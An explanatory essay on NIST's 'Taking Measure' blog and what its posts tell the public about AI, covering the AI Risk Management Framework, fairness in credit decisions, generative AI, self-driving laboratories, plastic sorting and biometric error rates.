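# Taking Measure, NIST's official blog, and what it tells the public about artificial intelligence

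## What the blog is, who writes it and how often it covers AI

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Department of Commerce agency that works on measurement and technical standards, runs an official blog called *Taking Measure*. NIST staff have written for it since January 2016, mostly short pieces for general readers about their own research, on subjects such as atomic clocks, fire safety, microplastics and quantum physics. A small share of the posts are about artificial intelligence.

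NIST dates from 1901 and has its headquarters in Gaithersburg, Maryland. Its mission, according to *NIST*, a profile of the agency in the trade magazine Quality Digest, is to promote US innovation and industrial competitiveness by advancing measurement science, standards and technology. Measurement science, or metrology, is the study of how to measure things reliably and state the uncertainty of the results. It is old and well developed for mass or time, but not for AI. Staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced models, wrote on NIST's separate CAISI blog that many AI evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured", let alone whether the measurements are valid.

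NIST is also a non-regulatory agency. It does not license AI products, and it cannot fine a company for ignoring its advice. Its guidance takes effect when a company adopts a procedure, a standards body writes it into an industry standard, or a customer asks for it in a contract. The agency's AI topic page, NIST's *Super intelligence*, describes its guidelines as voluntary and the international standards it supports as "voluntary and market-driven". NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which runs much of the AI work, presents itself as a "neutral convener" of organizations that disagree. NIST has a practical reason to explain its work to the public, since nobody adopts a framework they have never heard of. It is less clear whether a blog for general readers does much for adoption, since the people who make that decision in a hospital or a bank presumably read the guidance itself.

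NIST launched the blog on January 14, 2016, and its director, Willie May, wrote the first post. May, a chemist who had joined the agency nearly 45 years earlier, promised readers "a glimpse into our labs" and answers to some of their questions about science. He argued for having a blog because, by his figures, only 2 percent of the 300 million people in the US work in science and engineering, so many Americans will never meet a scientist or learn what one does. He introduced himself as an African American from segregated Alabama who at first saw chemistry as a way to a better life. His examples of NIST's work included graphene, forensic science and medical diagnosis, but not AI.

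In *Taking Measure Celebrates 10 Years of Science and Stories*, the blog's editor, Megan King, described two goals for the blog, which are to present the agency's research so that anyone can understand it and to give researchers a forum for their stories. Neither goal requires the blog to cover NIST's programs in proportion to their size or importance, so a program's absence is weak evidence about how much the agency cares about it, though readers probably won't learn about that program from the blog.

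### What a post looks like

*AI in the Doctor's Office*, by Ram Sriram, who heads the Software and Systems Division in the Information Technology Laboratory, has all the usual parts. Sriram begins with the familiar scene of a doctor typing while the patient talks, and explains that AI transcription could let the doctor look up from the screen. He then warns that a tool might give a confident wrong answer, or that an attacker might plant a "Trojan", a hidden manipulation that makes an AI system misbehave. His example is a sticker on a stop sign that led a self-driving car to mistake the sign for a speed limit sign.

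Sriram argues that standards can help innovation, using the example of Guido d'Arezzo, an eleventh-century monk whose system of musical notation grew into a standard that lets musicians play the work of people they have never met. He also writes that he carries a gene mutation for age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease, and may one day want the stem cell treatment that his colleagues use AI to check. He says a doctor and patient need to know the odds that an AI diagnosis of cancer is right, but he does not give those odds for any actual tool.

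A short biography of the author follows, and then the readers' comments.

A stored copy of the *Taking Measure* feed lists 40 posts from March 6, 2024 to February 26, 2025, and names authors for 37 of them. There are 32 different authors, and 27 of them appear only once. They include a librarian, a former summer intern and the agency's director. King wrote three of the posts herself, and Ben P. Stein, NIST's managing editor, wrote two. Not every post is a scientist's first-person account. Lawrence Goodman, for example, wrote about other people's research at NIST.

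Moderators check comments under a policy printed below each post. NIST publishes comments unedited if they are on topic and suitable for a family website. It rejects profanity, personal attacks, false or misleading information and the promotion of particular products. It also rejects any comment with a link to a non-government web page, presumably to guard against spam. A reader who thinks a post is wrong about AI can therefore say so, but cannot link to a university study as evidence.

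Within those limits the comments can be useful. One reader of Sriram's post reported that a doctor's office had refused to put the AI transcript on the patient portal, which left the patient no way to review it. The reply was that each electronic records system sets up its portal differently, and it suggested looking into the practice's policies. The reader wrote back that voice transcription makes mistakes, so patients need to see the notes. Sriram's post does not discuss this problem. Another commenter asked whether NIST's software was open source and got a list of four project pages.

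Posts also appear outside the blog. NIST's *About this blog* gives an address for reprint requests. *Quality Digest* ran a *Taking Measure* interview with the NIST scientist Tara Lovestead in May 2016, a few months after the launch, and the magazine now has an author page, *Megan King*, with the editor's biography from the blog. NIST's blog for manufacturers republished, with credit, a *Taking Measure* post on cybersecurity by Pat Toth. It is hard to establish how many people read the posts. NIST put the 2019 audience at tens of thousands in its review of that year, which appears on its archived category page *Information Technology*.

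### How much authority a post carries

NIST calls *Taking Measure* its official blog in the "About" text, but adds two paragraphs later that the views are the author's and "do not necessarily represent the views or policies of NIST".

Given the notice, "official" most likely means that NIST hosts the blog, employs its editor and decides what to publish, but does not commit itself to every sentence. The same notice appears on NIST's manufacturing blog and was already on *Taking Measure* in December 2020, so it is standard wording and not a response to anything specific written about AI.

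The notice works well enough for Sriram's remarks about music, but less well when the author is the director, as with May in 2016 or Laurie Locascio, who reviewed her three years in charge in a farewell post in December 2024. A director's account of the agency's achievements is hard to treat as one employee's opinion. The notice makes even less sense for the feed's three posts without a named author, because the views in them could only be NIST's. The notice appears in the blog's "About" text, and neither May's post nor Sriram's repeats it, so an outlet that reprints only the post will leave it out.

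When NIST wants to commit itself, it can use other forms, such as a news release, which reports in the agency's name something it has done. For example, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced on November 24 a draft on how to measure "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from an AI model's help. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that an executive order of September 29, 2026 directed NIST to use in its communications.) NIST's news listing gives the draft's Special Publication number and a February 22, 2027 deadline for public comments. The release is good evidence that the draft exists and that NIST wants comments on it. Readers have to open the draft for the advice itself, which NIST may change before the final version.

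A finished guideline carries more weight because it states what the agency recommends after outsiders have had a chance to object, though following it is still voluntary. A technical report's authority comes from its methods, data and references, which other specialists can check, and they can reject the conclusions if the work is poor. A blog post has gone through neither process. If Sriram writes that standards encourage innovation, the accurate citation is "Sriram argues", and a writer who wants to say "NIST recommends" would need to cite the guideline.

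### The framework behind the AI posts

Sriram ends by pointing readers to one such guideline, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (AI RMF), which NIST published in January 2023. Congress had directed NIST to develop it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST issued a formal request for information, held three workshops and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. The framework is a voluntary guide for organizations of any size or sector that design, deploy or use AI. It has four functions, called "govern", "map", "measure" and "manage". "Govern" covers the policies and responsibilities an organization needs at every stage. The other three apply to a particular system. "Map" means working out the setting in which people will use the system and what could go wrong there, "measure" means assessing those risks, and "manage" means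 choosing which risks to act on and acting on them. NIST is now revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

The framework's aim is "trustworthy AI", NIST's term for a system that is valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair. In NIST's wording, fair means that someone has managed the system's harmful biases, not that it has no bias at all. The list doesn't include general capability, so a very powerful model could lack most of these qualities.

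NIST also calls AI systems "socio-technical", meaning that social dynamics and human behavior influence how they work and what harm they do. A socio-technical approach considers a system's technical performance together with the people and institutions around it. The complaint under Sriram's post is an example. Suppose a transcription tool gets 99 words in 100 right. It is more dangerous in a clinic that keeps the notes from patients than in one where patients can read them and may catch the error. No test of the software alone would reveal that difference.

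### How often the blog covers AI

The 40 posts in the stored feed cover almost exactly a year, and NIST published 36 of them on a Wednesday. Two of the 40 headlines contain the term "AI". Bradley Sutliff's post of May 15, 2024, is about sorting recyclable waste, and Peter Beaucage's post of January 15, 2025, is about robots that help formulate medicines and shampoo. A third post, by Mei Lee Ngan on October 2, 2024, is about facial recognition. It could also count because modern facial recognition relies on machine learning, although neither its headline nor its summary mentions AI. AI posts therefore make up 5 percent of the year's total, or 7.5 percent if the facial recognition post is included. For comparison, four posts in the same year are about the early universe.

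None of the 40 titles or summaries mentions the US AI Safety Institute, even though it existed under that name for the whole period. NIST set up the institute to test advanced models, following the October 2023 executive order on AI.

These figures probably understate how often AI comes up, because they cover only titles and one- or two-sentence summaries. Locascio's farewell post is the most likely to discuss AI without its summary showing it. Cybersecurity gives some idea of the possible error. Only two of the 40 headlines contain that word, but NIST's *Cybersecurity and privacy* category page listed 58 posts in December 2026, or about one in eight of the 465 posts in the archive that September. Either headlines miss many relevant posts, or the blog wrote more about security in other years, or both.

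The full count ends on February 26, 2025. After that date, only individual posts are available, which give an impression of how often the blog covers AI but not a percentage. Sriram's post is one of them, since it is absent from the feed and NIST's AI topic page lists it above Beaucage's. King's anniversary selection of ten memorable posts, from January 2026, includes one about AI, by Justyna Zwolak on the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace. Three posts from late 2026 don't mention AI in their titles or summaries, by either its old name or its new one. NIST (2026) wrote about the agency's inventions in September. *Measurement Research Could Help Devices Tell You If They've Been Tampered With* (Horansky, 2026), published in October, covers radio-frequency fingerprinting as a protection against substandard devices. On December 2, NIST (2026) published a post on measurement research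 for advanced computer chips, which is at least related to AI.

In November 2026, the box of blog posts on the topic page listed three posts, by Sriram, Beaucage and Sutliff, from newest to oldest. If NIST's website automatically fills the box with the latest posts in the category, the agency had filed only one new post under AI in the 22 months after January 2025. That conclusion doesn't follow if an editor picks the posts by hand.

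## What the posts on bias and generative AI argue

Two *Taking Measure* posts make a general case to the public about AI, and neither page shows a date. Apostol Vassilev, who supervises a research team in NIST's Computer Security Division, wrote *Powerful AI Is Already Here*. He describes a NIST report from March 2022 as last year's, so his post dates from 2023. Elham Tabassi, NIST's chief AI advisor at the time, wrote *Minimizing Harms and Maximizing the Potential of Generative AI*. She writes that NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework "in January" and has since convened working groups on generative AI. NIST launched its public working group on that subject in June 2023, according to a timeline NIST (2024) gave its advisory committee, so her post dates from the second half of that year. Her biography mentions an honor from September 2023, which would narrow the date to the last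 four months of 2023 unless NIST updated the biography later.

### Vassilev on fairness in lending

Vassilev first says that AI already affects people who have never used a chatbot, because their bank or doctor's office may use it without their knowledge. He argues that fairness depends on context. People have lent money at interest since ancient Mesopotamia, and ideas of a fair loan have changed since. A mortgage involves far more checking than a car loan because the sum is larger. People may also feel a decision is unfair even if the data shows no bias. He concludes that finance, health care and hiring each need their own realistic definitions of fairness, and that each task needs its own datasets for building and testing models.

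The mortgage comparison shows that the amount of checking should depend on what is at stake, but a lender could still use one definition of fairness for both loans. A better argument for Vassilev's conclusion is that two reasonable definitions can conflict when applied to the same kind of loan.

In an invented example, 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for the same loan. In group A, 80 would repay it, and in group B, 50 would. The lender's model predicts perfectly who will repay. If fairness means treating people the same when they are equally likely to repay, the lender should approve the 80 and the 50. If fairness means equal approval rates, that result is unfair, because 80 percent of one group gets a loan and only 50 percent of the other. The lender could instead approve 65 people from each group, but it would then refuse 15 people in group A who would have repaid and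 lend to 15 in group B who will default, which would hurt those borrowers as well as the lender.

A better model would not remove the conflict. Let *t* be the share of would-be repayers whom the lender approves, and *f* the share of would-be defaulters whom it approves. Treating like applicants alike means using the same *t* and the same *f* in both groups. Equal approval rates then require 80*t* + 20*f* = 50*t* + 50*f*, which gives *t* = *f*. The lender can therefore satisfy both definitions only by approving would-be defaulters at the same rate as would-be repayers, which it could do without a model.

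Vassilev's argument about historical data is a reason to question the 80 and the 50, which the example takes as given. Machine learning systems learn from past records, and those records reflect the prejudices of their time. Suppose loan officers used to charge group B higher interest. Some of the people who defaulted might have repaid their loans at group A's rate. A model could predict defaults accurately and still perpetuate the old unfairness, and its accuracy would seem to justify it. Deleting the group label may not help. Crystal Grant, a technology fellow at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), points out in an essay on the ACLU of Tennessee website that a tool can encode race through zip codes.

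Vassilev also asks what happens when a person makes the credit decision with an AI system's help. He writes that people are inconsistent whatever their training, and that machines are more consistent but not fair. The two sets of biases might compound each other or cancel out, which he says is not well understood. He was blunter in 2022, complaining to FedScoop that people assume "if you throw an innocent person in there all the problems go away". This discussion is the most useful part of the post, because "a human makes the final decision" is a common reassurance and Vassilev tells readers that nobody has shown it works.

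One commenter, who works on AI guidelines for software teams at the Defense Department, objected to separate rules for AI. Ordinary software usually runs on the same data as AI, so the commenter wanted NIST to apply its bias work to all software. That seems right for lending, where a crude scoring rule in a spreadsheet could discriminate as much as a neural network.

### What the 2022 bias report adds

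The post is based on *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), also known as SP 1270. The report divides AI bias into three categories. Statistical bias is a systematic distortion, for example from a dataset with too few people of one ethnic group. Human bias comes from the way people think, such as when officials consider someone a more likely suspect because of where he lives. Systemic bias comes from institutions operating in ways that disadvantage certain groups, whether or not anyone intends it. Schwartz and colleagues criticize most remedies for dealing with datasets and algorithms while overlooking the human and systemic sources.

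Vassilev's post covers human bias well but mostly leaves out the role of institutions. He treats past discrimination as something that got into the data, and his remedy is to understand the data and "adjust for biases". Schwartz and colleagues consider such work vital but insufficient. If a bank has no branches in a poor district, or markets its best loans elsewhere, adjusting the training data will not fix that.

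The more serious omission is discrimination law. The post doesn't mention race or sex either, and a reader could come away thinking that a bank may choose whichever definition of fairness it likes. Schwartz and colleagues added a section on the legal context after public comments on their draft. US courts distinguish disparate treatment, treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race, from disparate impact, where a rule that looks neutral falls more heavily on a protected group. If A and B in the invented example were racial groups, a single cutoff could raise a question of disparate impact, while separate cutoffs chosen to equalize approvals could raise one of disparate treatment. Schwartz and colleagues add that regulators and courts have no uniform way to measure illegal bias.

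Vassilev also writes about how NIST can "eliminate" bias, but according to the report he coauthored, an AI system can't have zero risk of bias. The report even describes some bias as beneficial, such as the preferences a shopping site learns from its customers. The difference is probably just the looser language of a blog, but Vassilev promises more in the post than in the report.

### The credit study that Vassilev announced

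Vassilev told readers that NIST was starting a study of consumer credit underwriting, which is how lenders decide whom to lend to and on what terms. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds demonstrations with technology companies, was to run it. *Mitigating AI/ML Bias in Context* (Vassilev, Booth and Souppaya, 2022), a draft plan for the study, was published in August 2022, and the center held a workshop that month. The workshop slides, *Workshop Overview & Background* (Vassilev, 2022), set out four scenarios. Three were about where to correct bias: in the data before training, in the model itself, or afterwards in the output of a model that nobody can look inside. The other was about people and AI making decisions together, with a focus on cognitive biases.

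NIST released the final plan on November 8, 2022. It promised a Federal Register notice "in the coming months", through which companies could apply to join, and later a free practice guide. There is no sign that NIST published either. NIST's *NCCoE Project Portfolio* (2026), a January draft, covers the center's active, new and concluding projects. Its five AI projects deal with the identity of software agents, the vision of autonomous vehicles, cybersecurity risks from AI, a chatbot, and Dioptra, the software test platform that the credit study was going to use. The portfolio doesn't list the study, and Vassilev is now the contact for the vehicle project.

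NIST does not seem to have explained what happened. The notice was already more than two years late in July 2025, when the White House gave the instruction to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI framework, so that instruction cannot have caused the original delay. NIST's slides from March 2026 list financial services as a subject for online roundtables on what keeps the industry from adopting AI (NIST, 2026). Vassilev's post has no update, so readers are still told that NIST is recruiting partners for the study.

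### Tabassi on generative AI

Tabassi's post is about tools such as ChatGPT that produce text or images on request. She compares them with social media, whose founders hoped to bring people together and partly succeeded, but whose platforms also led to hate speech, bullying and damage to teenagers' self-esteem. She argues that society has a chance to think about such harms from the start with generative AI. The comparison is a good warning for general readers, but it does less to show that early thought is enough, because a company can foresee a harm and still profit from it. Tabassi says little about that case. She writes that many technology companies have already agreed to follow NIST's guidelines voluntarily, but she doesn't name any.

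She presents the AI RMF as a way to help technology companies think through the products they create. She does not mention that the framework is also for organizations that only use AI, such as a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool. She explains the socio-technical approach clearly and usefully admits that it is new for NIST, which is more than a century old.

### From measuring to improving

Tabassi explains what NIST would do next by citing Lord Kelvin, the nineteenth-century physicist, for the saying that if you cannot measure something, you cannot improve it. (Kelvin's recorded remark, from an 1883 lecture, was that knowledge is meagre and unsatisfactory without numbers.) The saying holds for her own work on fingerprint images, where she developed a way to measure quality that became an international standard. A score like that can be checked against a separate result, such as matching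 errors. If images with low scores cause more errors, the score is a good one, and an engineer who raises it has probably made the system better.

Fairness has no such outside check. In the invented credit example, moving from 80 and 50 approvals to 65 and 65 gives the lender a perfect score on equal approval rates but a worse score on treating similar applicants alike. Both measurements are exact, but neither shows whether the change was an improvement. Someone first has to decide, based on values and law, which kind of fairness matters for this loan.

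The National Fair Housing Alliance (2026) had the same difficulty when it applied NIST's draft guidance on testing language models to a realistic case. It considered whether several models would steer homebuyers by race when recommending houses, and concluded that the "highest-stakes decisions" were about what to measure and why. The alliance has an interest in this finding because it wants NIST to add civil rights requirements at that stage, but the arithmetic above also supports it.

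A weaker version of the saying is still true. Without approval figures for each group, nobody would notice the gap between 80 and 50. Measurement is useful for exposing such a problem and for checking whether a remedy did what its designers intended. Tabassi writes that she approached fingerprints as a technical problem with a technical solution and has learned that AI is different, but she doesn't say how Kelvin's rule should change. The AI RMF handles this better than the post because it includes "map", the study of the setting, alongside "measure" and leaves the choice of what to do to "manage".

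Choi (2025), in *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, sees the opposite weakness in the framework. He argues that NIST's recent risk frameworks "disavow concrete metrics or outcomes", and that people are mistaken to hope for federal safety standards from them. If he is right, Tabassi made the case for measurement at an agency whose main AI guide leaves most of the measuring to others, though she did tell readers that the benchmarks were still being developed.

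### Authentic images and common tests

Tabassi thinks the public will not win a "cat and mouse" game of spotting deepfakes. She suggests marking genuine photos and videos instead and teaching people to look for the mark, much as some social media companies verify the accounts of well-known people. The advantage is that honest publishers would do the work, and nobody would need a detector that keeps up with every new generator. But a genuine photo from a witness with an old phone would have no mark, and might look suspicious for that reason. The analogy was also badly timed, because Twitter had by then begun selling its check mark to subscribers.

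NIST followed this up. THE Journal's *NIST Introduces National Generative AI Testing Program* (2024) reported that the October 2023 executive order on AI called for standards on detecting AI-generated content and authenticating official content. NIST issued a draft report on synthetic content in April 2024 and published the final version, an overview of technical approaches, that November. In a draft plan for AI standards, summarized in Hogan Lovells' *Mitigating Generative AI Risks*, NIST also asked whether ways to show the origin of digital content urgently needed standardization. This guidance falls short of a mark that people habitually look for.

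By March 2026 the emphasis had moved to detection. NIST was planning a benchmark for the tools that forensic examiners use on suspected deepfakes, with a first kit of data and tools due that September. The agency had returned to an approach that Tabassi had expected to fail. But courts have to judge images that nobody marked, and her proposal offers them little help with those.

Tabassi also proposed common tests for language models. If a company says "Trust us, we tested this language model", she asks, how can anyone know that it tested the model well? She wanted accepted practices that every platform could use, so that the public would have more confidence in the output and developers could find the gaps together. In March 2026 NIST had an outline of a general testing standard, with the full text still to come, and was about to close comments on draft guidelines for automated evaluations.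 It was still issuing new drafts on evaluation in November. These documents are not yet the industry norm that Tabassi described.

In comments on the guidelines for automated evaluations, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and 17 other groups asked NIST for benchmarks specific to fields such as housing and lending (EPIC, 2026). Vassilev had made the same point about context on the blog three years earlier, writing that AI needed datasets specific to such fields.

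### Critics of NIST's idea of trust

The best-known objections to NIST's language of trust are about its reports and do not discuss *Taking Measure*. They date from 2021, before either post.

Os Keyes, then a PhD student at the University of Washington, criticized NIST's draft "Trust and Artificial Intelligence" in *Standard Evasions*, published in Real Life. The draft modeled trust as a quantity that depends on a system's attributes, such as security and objectivity, and on the user's, such as age, gender and personality. Keyes objected that this model measures whether people trust a system but not whether they should, and that it assumes one person chooses to use one system for one purpose. A worker whose employer installs tracking software has made no such choice, and may keep using it to avoid losing the job. Keyes and two colleagues had interviewed transgender people about voice assistants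 such as Alexa and Siri, and found that the interviewees expected the assistants to work but distrusted Apple's and Amazon's motives.

In the announcement that Security Magazine quoted, NIST answered that the draft was meant "to understand how humans experience trust" and was one part of a broader effort on trustworthy AI. This is a fair reply to part of the criticism. Researchers can study how patients judge doctors without believing that all doctors are good, and NIST was working separately on bias, security and reliability. But the reply doesn't address the point about voice assistants. Schwartz and colleagues write that trustworthy AI is also about whether a system "does what is claimed", while Keyes's interviewees were worried about systems that did what was claimed.

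The ACLU objected to the draft of the bias report. Grant argued that technical standards alone cannot earn the public's trust, and that NIST put the burden on the public to trust more when institutions should first prove that they deserve trust. She wrote that a designer who sets the line between high and low risk in a bail tool is making policy. She asked for independent audits with public results, appeals and compensation for people a tool misjudges, and clear standards for when to abandon a system. *Comment of 20 Civil Rights and Community-Based Organizations* (2021) was harsher, and called the draft's focus on fixing the algorithm "unhelpful and dangerously idealistic".

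NIST conceded much of this. In its release on the final report, it acknowledged that purely technical efforts against bias "will come up short", and Reva Schwartz, the lead author, said that the new emphasis on social context was the main change from the draft. The report also says that no combination of existing practices is a cure. The ACLU was still unsatisfied in September 2022, when it asked, in a letter on a draft of the AI RMF, for more guidance on whether to build or deploy AI at all. The finished framework does tell organizations to use what they learn from the "map" function in an initial "go/no-go decision". But the organization that wants the system makes that decision, and because the guidance is voluntary, a bank or court that has lost the public's trust can ignore it.

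## How the blog shows AI at work in NIST's laboratories

Some *Taking Measure* authors write about AI that they use or test in their own work. Their claims are narrower than those of Vassilev and Tabassi and usually easier to check. For example, someone can put a coating in salt water and see whether it corrodes. NIST now shows these posts first. An earlier copy of its AI topic page, *Artificial intelligence*, linked to posts by Vassilev and Tabassi and one on wind turbines, but by November 2026 all three posts featured there were about applications.

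### Robots that work beside people

Jeremy Marvel opens a post with the line "I was told there would be robots" and asks why he still has no sociable robot at home. Quality Digest reprinted the post as *How Metrology Influences the User Experience in Human-Robot Interactions* (Marvel, 2019). He answers that a robot built for one task can have controls that suit the task, while the maker of a general-purpose robot has to guess what people will do with it.

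Marvel mentions AI only in passing but describes a measurement problem that also affects it. Before selling a robot, vendors had no way to measure how well people would work with it. The best evidence came from users' own reports. NIST was starting a project to develop objective tests, partly to maintain workers' trust in what a robot can do. Marvel expected people to gain confidence in a robot if it adjusted to them in ways that seemed intentional and appropriate.

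In an earlier post, *Helping Robots Be Less Robotic*, Craig Schlenoff wanted to measure agility, which includes a robot's ability to recover after dropping a part. A tester can make the robot drop a part and watch what it does. A worker's confidence in a robot is harder to interpret, because the worker can be confident in a robot that is about to fail. A useful test would have to compare the worker's confidence with the robot's record. The research plan for NIST's human-robot interaction project includes "models of trust".

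### A robot that chooses its own experiments

In *How Robots Could Teach Us to Trust AI* (2020), Jason Hattrick-Simpers, then a materials engineer at NIST, writes that AI cannot explain the patterns it finds and predicts badly outside the data it learned from. A baseball manager's model might pick the best batter on the team, but it would be useless for picking one from the stands. Newton's laws, by contrast, explain the flight of a baseball and also work for a ham sandwich, but they fail for an electron in a molecule. Hattrick-Simpers wants to combine the two in "scientific AI", which builds physical laws into the model.

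The page for the NIST project behind the post has a good example, the Butler-Volmer equation, which describes the electric current at a metal surface where a reaction such as corrosion is taking place. In its simplest form it is

*i* = *i*₀ [exp(*αFη*/*RT*) − exp(−(1 − *α*)*Fη*/*RT*)]

Here *i* is the current per unit of area, *η* is how far the voltage is from equilibrium, *T* is the temperature, and *F* and *R* are physical constants. *i*₀ and *α* depend on the material and its surroundings. An ordinary machine learning model would predict the corrosion rate directly from the alloy's ingredients, while a scientific AI would predict *i*₀ and *α* and use the equation to calculate the rate. A chemist could then see, for instance, that an alloy resists corrosion because its *i*₀ is low. The model could still be wrong about *i*₀ for an unfamiliar alloy, so the equation reduces the extrapolation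 problem but doesn't remove it.

Hattrick-Simpers writes about "our scientific AIs" as if the team already had them, but this kind of AI is described on the project page as a long-term goal. His team was more careful in the comments, telling a reader that doing this in a general way is hard.

The team had a working robot made of syringes, tubes and electrodes. Its AI model chooses a coating to try, based on every earlier experiment in the lab. The robot mixes the ingredients, coats a surface and tests the coating, and the model uses the test result to choose the next one. In January 2020 the team took the robot to a synchrotron, a source of very bright X-rays, at Brookhaven National Laboratory. In a week it learned to make corrosion-resistant coatings of zinc and nickel. A photo shows five members of the group on tricycles, which they rode around the building while the robots worked.

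To choose well, the model needs an estimate of its own uncertainty. The project uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives each untested material a predicted value and an uncertainty, which is usually larger for materials unlike those already tested. Hattrick-Simpers doesn't give his robot's rule for choosing, but a common one is to add the uncertainty to the prediction and take the highest total. Suppose the model predicts a score of 80, give or take 2, for coating A, and 70, give or take 15, for coating B. The totals are 82 and 85, so the robot would make B. Even if B turns out badly, the test adds data on a kind of coating the model had little data on. *Autonomous laboratories*, a NIST page that links to this post, describes the typical goal of such a loop as getting the most knowledge from each experiment.

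The loop catches a bad prediction quickly because the robot makes and tests the coating. According to Hattrick-Simpers, the team can also tell that the AI has reached the limits of what it can predict reliably when no known model explains a series of results. A faulty instrument is more dangerous because the model learns from its wrong readings. He gives the example of a radar gun that reads 100 miles per hour for a 95-mile-per-hour pitch, and a model that then predicts a hit of 193 meters, plus or minus 193 meters. Without air resistance, distance grows with the square of speed, so an error of that size in a ball's speed would change the distance by only about 11 percent. His point is that nobody yet understands well when models magnify a small error into one as large as 100 percent. NIST publishes reference datasets that test how an algorithm handles uncertain or wrong data.

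Hattrick-Simpers also reports a hundredfold increase in the rate of discovering new coating materials, but he doesn't say what he compared it with. One commenter called the post "troubling" and full of excessive claims, such as that AI can fit any dataset. That claim is roughly true, but it isn't a point in AI's favor, because a model flexible enough to fit anything will also fit noise. The commenter's point about automation was stronger. Laboratories already used machines to test many samples quickly, so without a baseline, readers can't tell how much of the gain came from the AI and how much from the robot.

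Self-driving laboratories have produced results, but researchers still expect more from them. Maruyama, Takeuchi and Hattrick-Simpers (2025) wrote in *Autonomous Experimentation and Self-Driving Labs for Materials Synthesis Using Deposition Techniques* that the approach "promises" to speed up materials research by orders of magnitude. Another NIST project has made some progress in explaining AI's predictions. Justyna Zwolak introduced the blog's readers to AI for quantum dots, tiny devices that could serve in quantum computers, in *Ebb and Flow* (2020). She also coauthored *Automation of Quantum Dot Measurement Analysis via Explainable Machine Learning* (Schug, Kovach and colleagues, 2025), which reports a method that explains its predictions better without losing accuracy.

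### New recipes for shampoo and medicine

Peter Beaucage's January 2025 post, *Robots and AI Are Working Together to Bring You Better Medicines, Shampoo and More*, describes a similar loop for liquid products. If a shampoo company can no longer buy a key ingredient, finding a replacement that works with the rest of the recipe can take months of trial and error.

At NIST's Autonomous Formulation Laboratory, people put the ingredients into vials and tell a computer what they are. A robot with a pipette mixes a sample of about 30 microliters. A drop of that volume would be nearly 4 millimeters across, though Beaucage says it is less than a dot of ink from a fine pen. The laboratory then sends neutrons or X-rays through the sample, and their scattering shows how its molecules are arranged. The AI predicts which structure will best meet the manufacturer's goals and sends the robot instructions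 for the next mixture.

People therefore choose the ingredients and the goal at the start, and the company tests the product at the end. Beaucage says "you can't trust it without extensive product testing". The measurement in between catches only some errors. If the AI predicts the wrong structure, the next scattering result will show it. But if someone mislabels a vial, the robot may produce a good sample whose recorded recipe is wrong. Scattering also can't detect whether a shampoo with exactly the structure the company wanted would sting people's eyes.

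Beaucage's main evidence is that the robot did a job for a pharmaceutical company in hours that might otherwise have taken months. He doesn't name the company or the drug, or say how many samples the robot made. The comparison is plausible for finding a recipe, but the hours don't include the company's own testing. NIST is publishing the method so that others can reproduce it, and their results should eventually provide better evidence than a single job for an unnamed company.

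### Sorting plastic and designing turbine blades

Bradley Sutliff's May 2024 post, *From Trash to Cash*, is about polyolefins, a group of plastics used in milk bottles, grocery bags and takeout containers. They make up about 40 percent of the world's plastic production and are among the hardest plastics to sort. If a few bags get into a batch of milk bottles, they will degrade at the temperature needed to melt the bottles, and the new bottles may come out yellow.

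Sutliff shines near-infrared light on a plastic and records what it reflects. A machine learning model compares the signal with those of known plastics. His team first showed that reflected light could reveal almost the same information about polyethylene's density as the usual method of weighing it in different liquids, but much faster. He reports 95 to 98 percent accuracy in sorting polyolefins, but doesn't say whether the samples were clean or actual trash. He calls the research very preliminary and warns that color and shape change the signal.

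A recycler also needs to know how pure each sorted pile is, which accuracy alone does not show. If a machine sorts 900 milk bottles and 100 bags and gets 95 percent of each right, the bottle pile contains 855 bottles and 5 bags, so it is over 99 percent pure. The bag pile contains 95 bags and 45 bottles, so nearly a third of it is the wrong plastic. Sutliff says that the price of a bale depends on its assumed purity. That purity depends on the mix of plastics on the conveyor belt as well as on the model.

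*Riding the Wind* (Grey, 2024) describes using geometry and AI to design wind turbine blades. Designers usually need 100 to 200 numbers to describe a blade. Grey and his colleagues reduced this to four, which he credits entirely to the geometry, not the AI. They trained a geometry model on shapes from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), used it to generate tens of thousands of new shapes, and calculated how air would flow around each one using physics-based models. NREL then trained an AI to work backward from the desired aerodynamics to a shape.

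He says the team trusts the AI because it can only recommend shapes that the geometry model can describe, which rules out "wild wiggling" ones. This is a good way to prevent absurd designs, but a sensible-looking blade can still perform worse than the calculation predicts. A commenter asked whether anyone had compared the models with real blades in real wind, and got no answer. NREL estimated that the new designs could cut the cost of wind energy by about 1 percent, which would have saved $288 million in 2021 if every existing turbine had used them.

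### Testing other people's facial recognition

Companies write facial recognition software, and NIST tests it. In *Facing the Facts to Keep Our Biometrics Secure*, Ngan describes dressing up as Ron Swanson, a television character with a mustache, and finding that her phone would not unlock. Researchers call an attempt to look like another person, or just unlike oneself, a "presentation attack".

The basic measurements are easier to follow in another *Taking Measure* post, *A Tale of Two Errors*, by Greg Fiumara, who tests fingerprint software at NIST. The software compares two images and gives a similarity score. If the score is above a threshold, it declares a match. NIST runs the software on millions of images and calculates two rates:

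- The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score above the threshold.
- The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons of the same person that fail to reach it.

Raising the threshold reduces the first rate and increases the second. A company can always improve one rate by worsening the other, so a fair comparison of two products needs both.

Which error matters more depends on the use. Fiumara suggests that a phone might let in one stranger in 10,000. At the same setting, a police search comparing one face with a million others could produce about 100 false matches. He notes that real search systems are more complicated, and NIST uses separate error rates for them. When a phone rejects its owner, the owner types a password. In a criminal case, a missed match may leave the culprit free, and a false match may implicate an innocent person.

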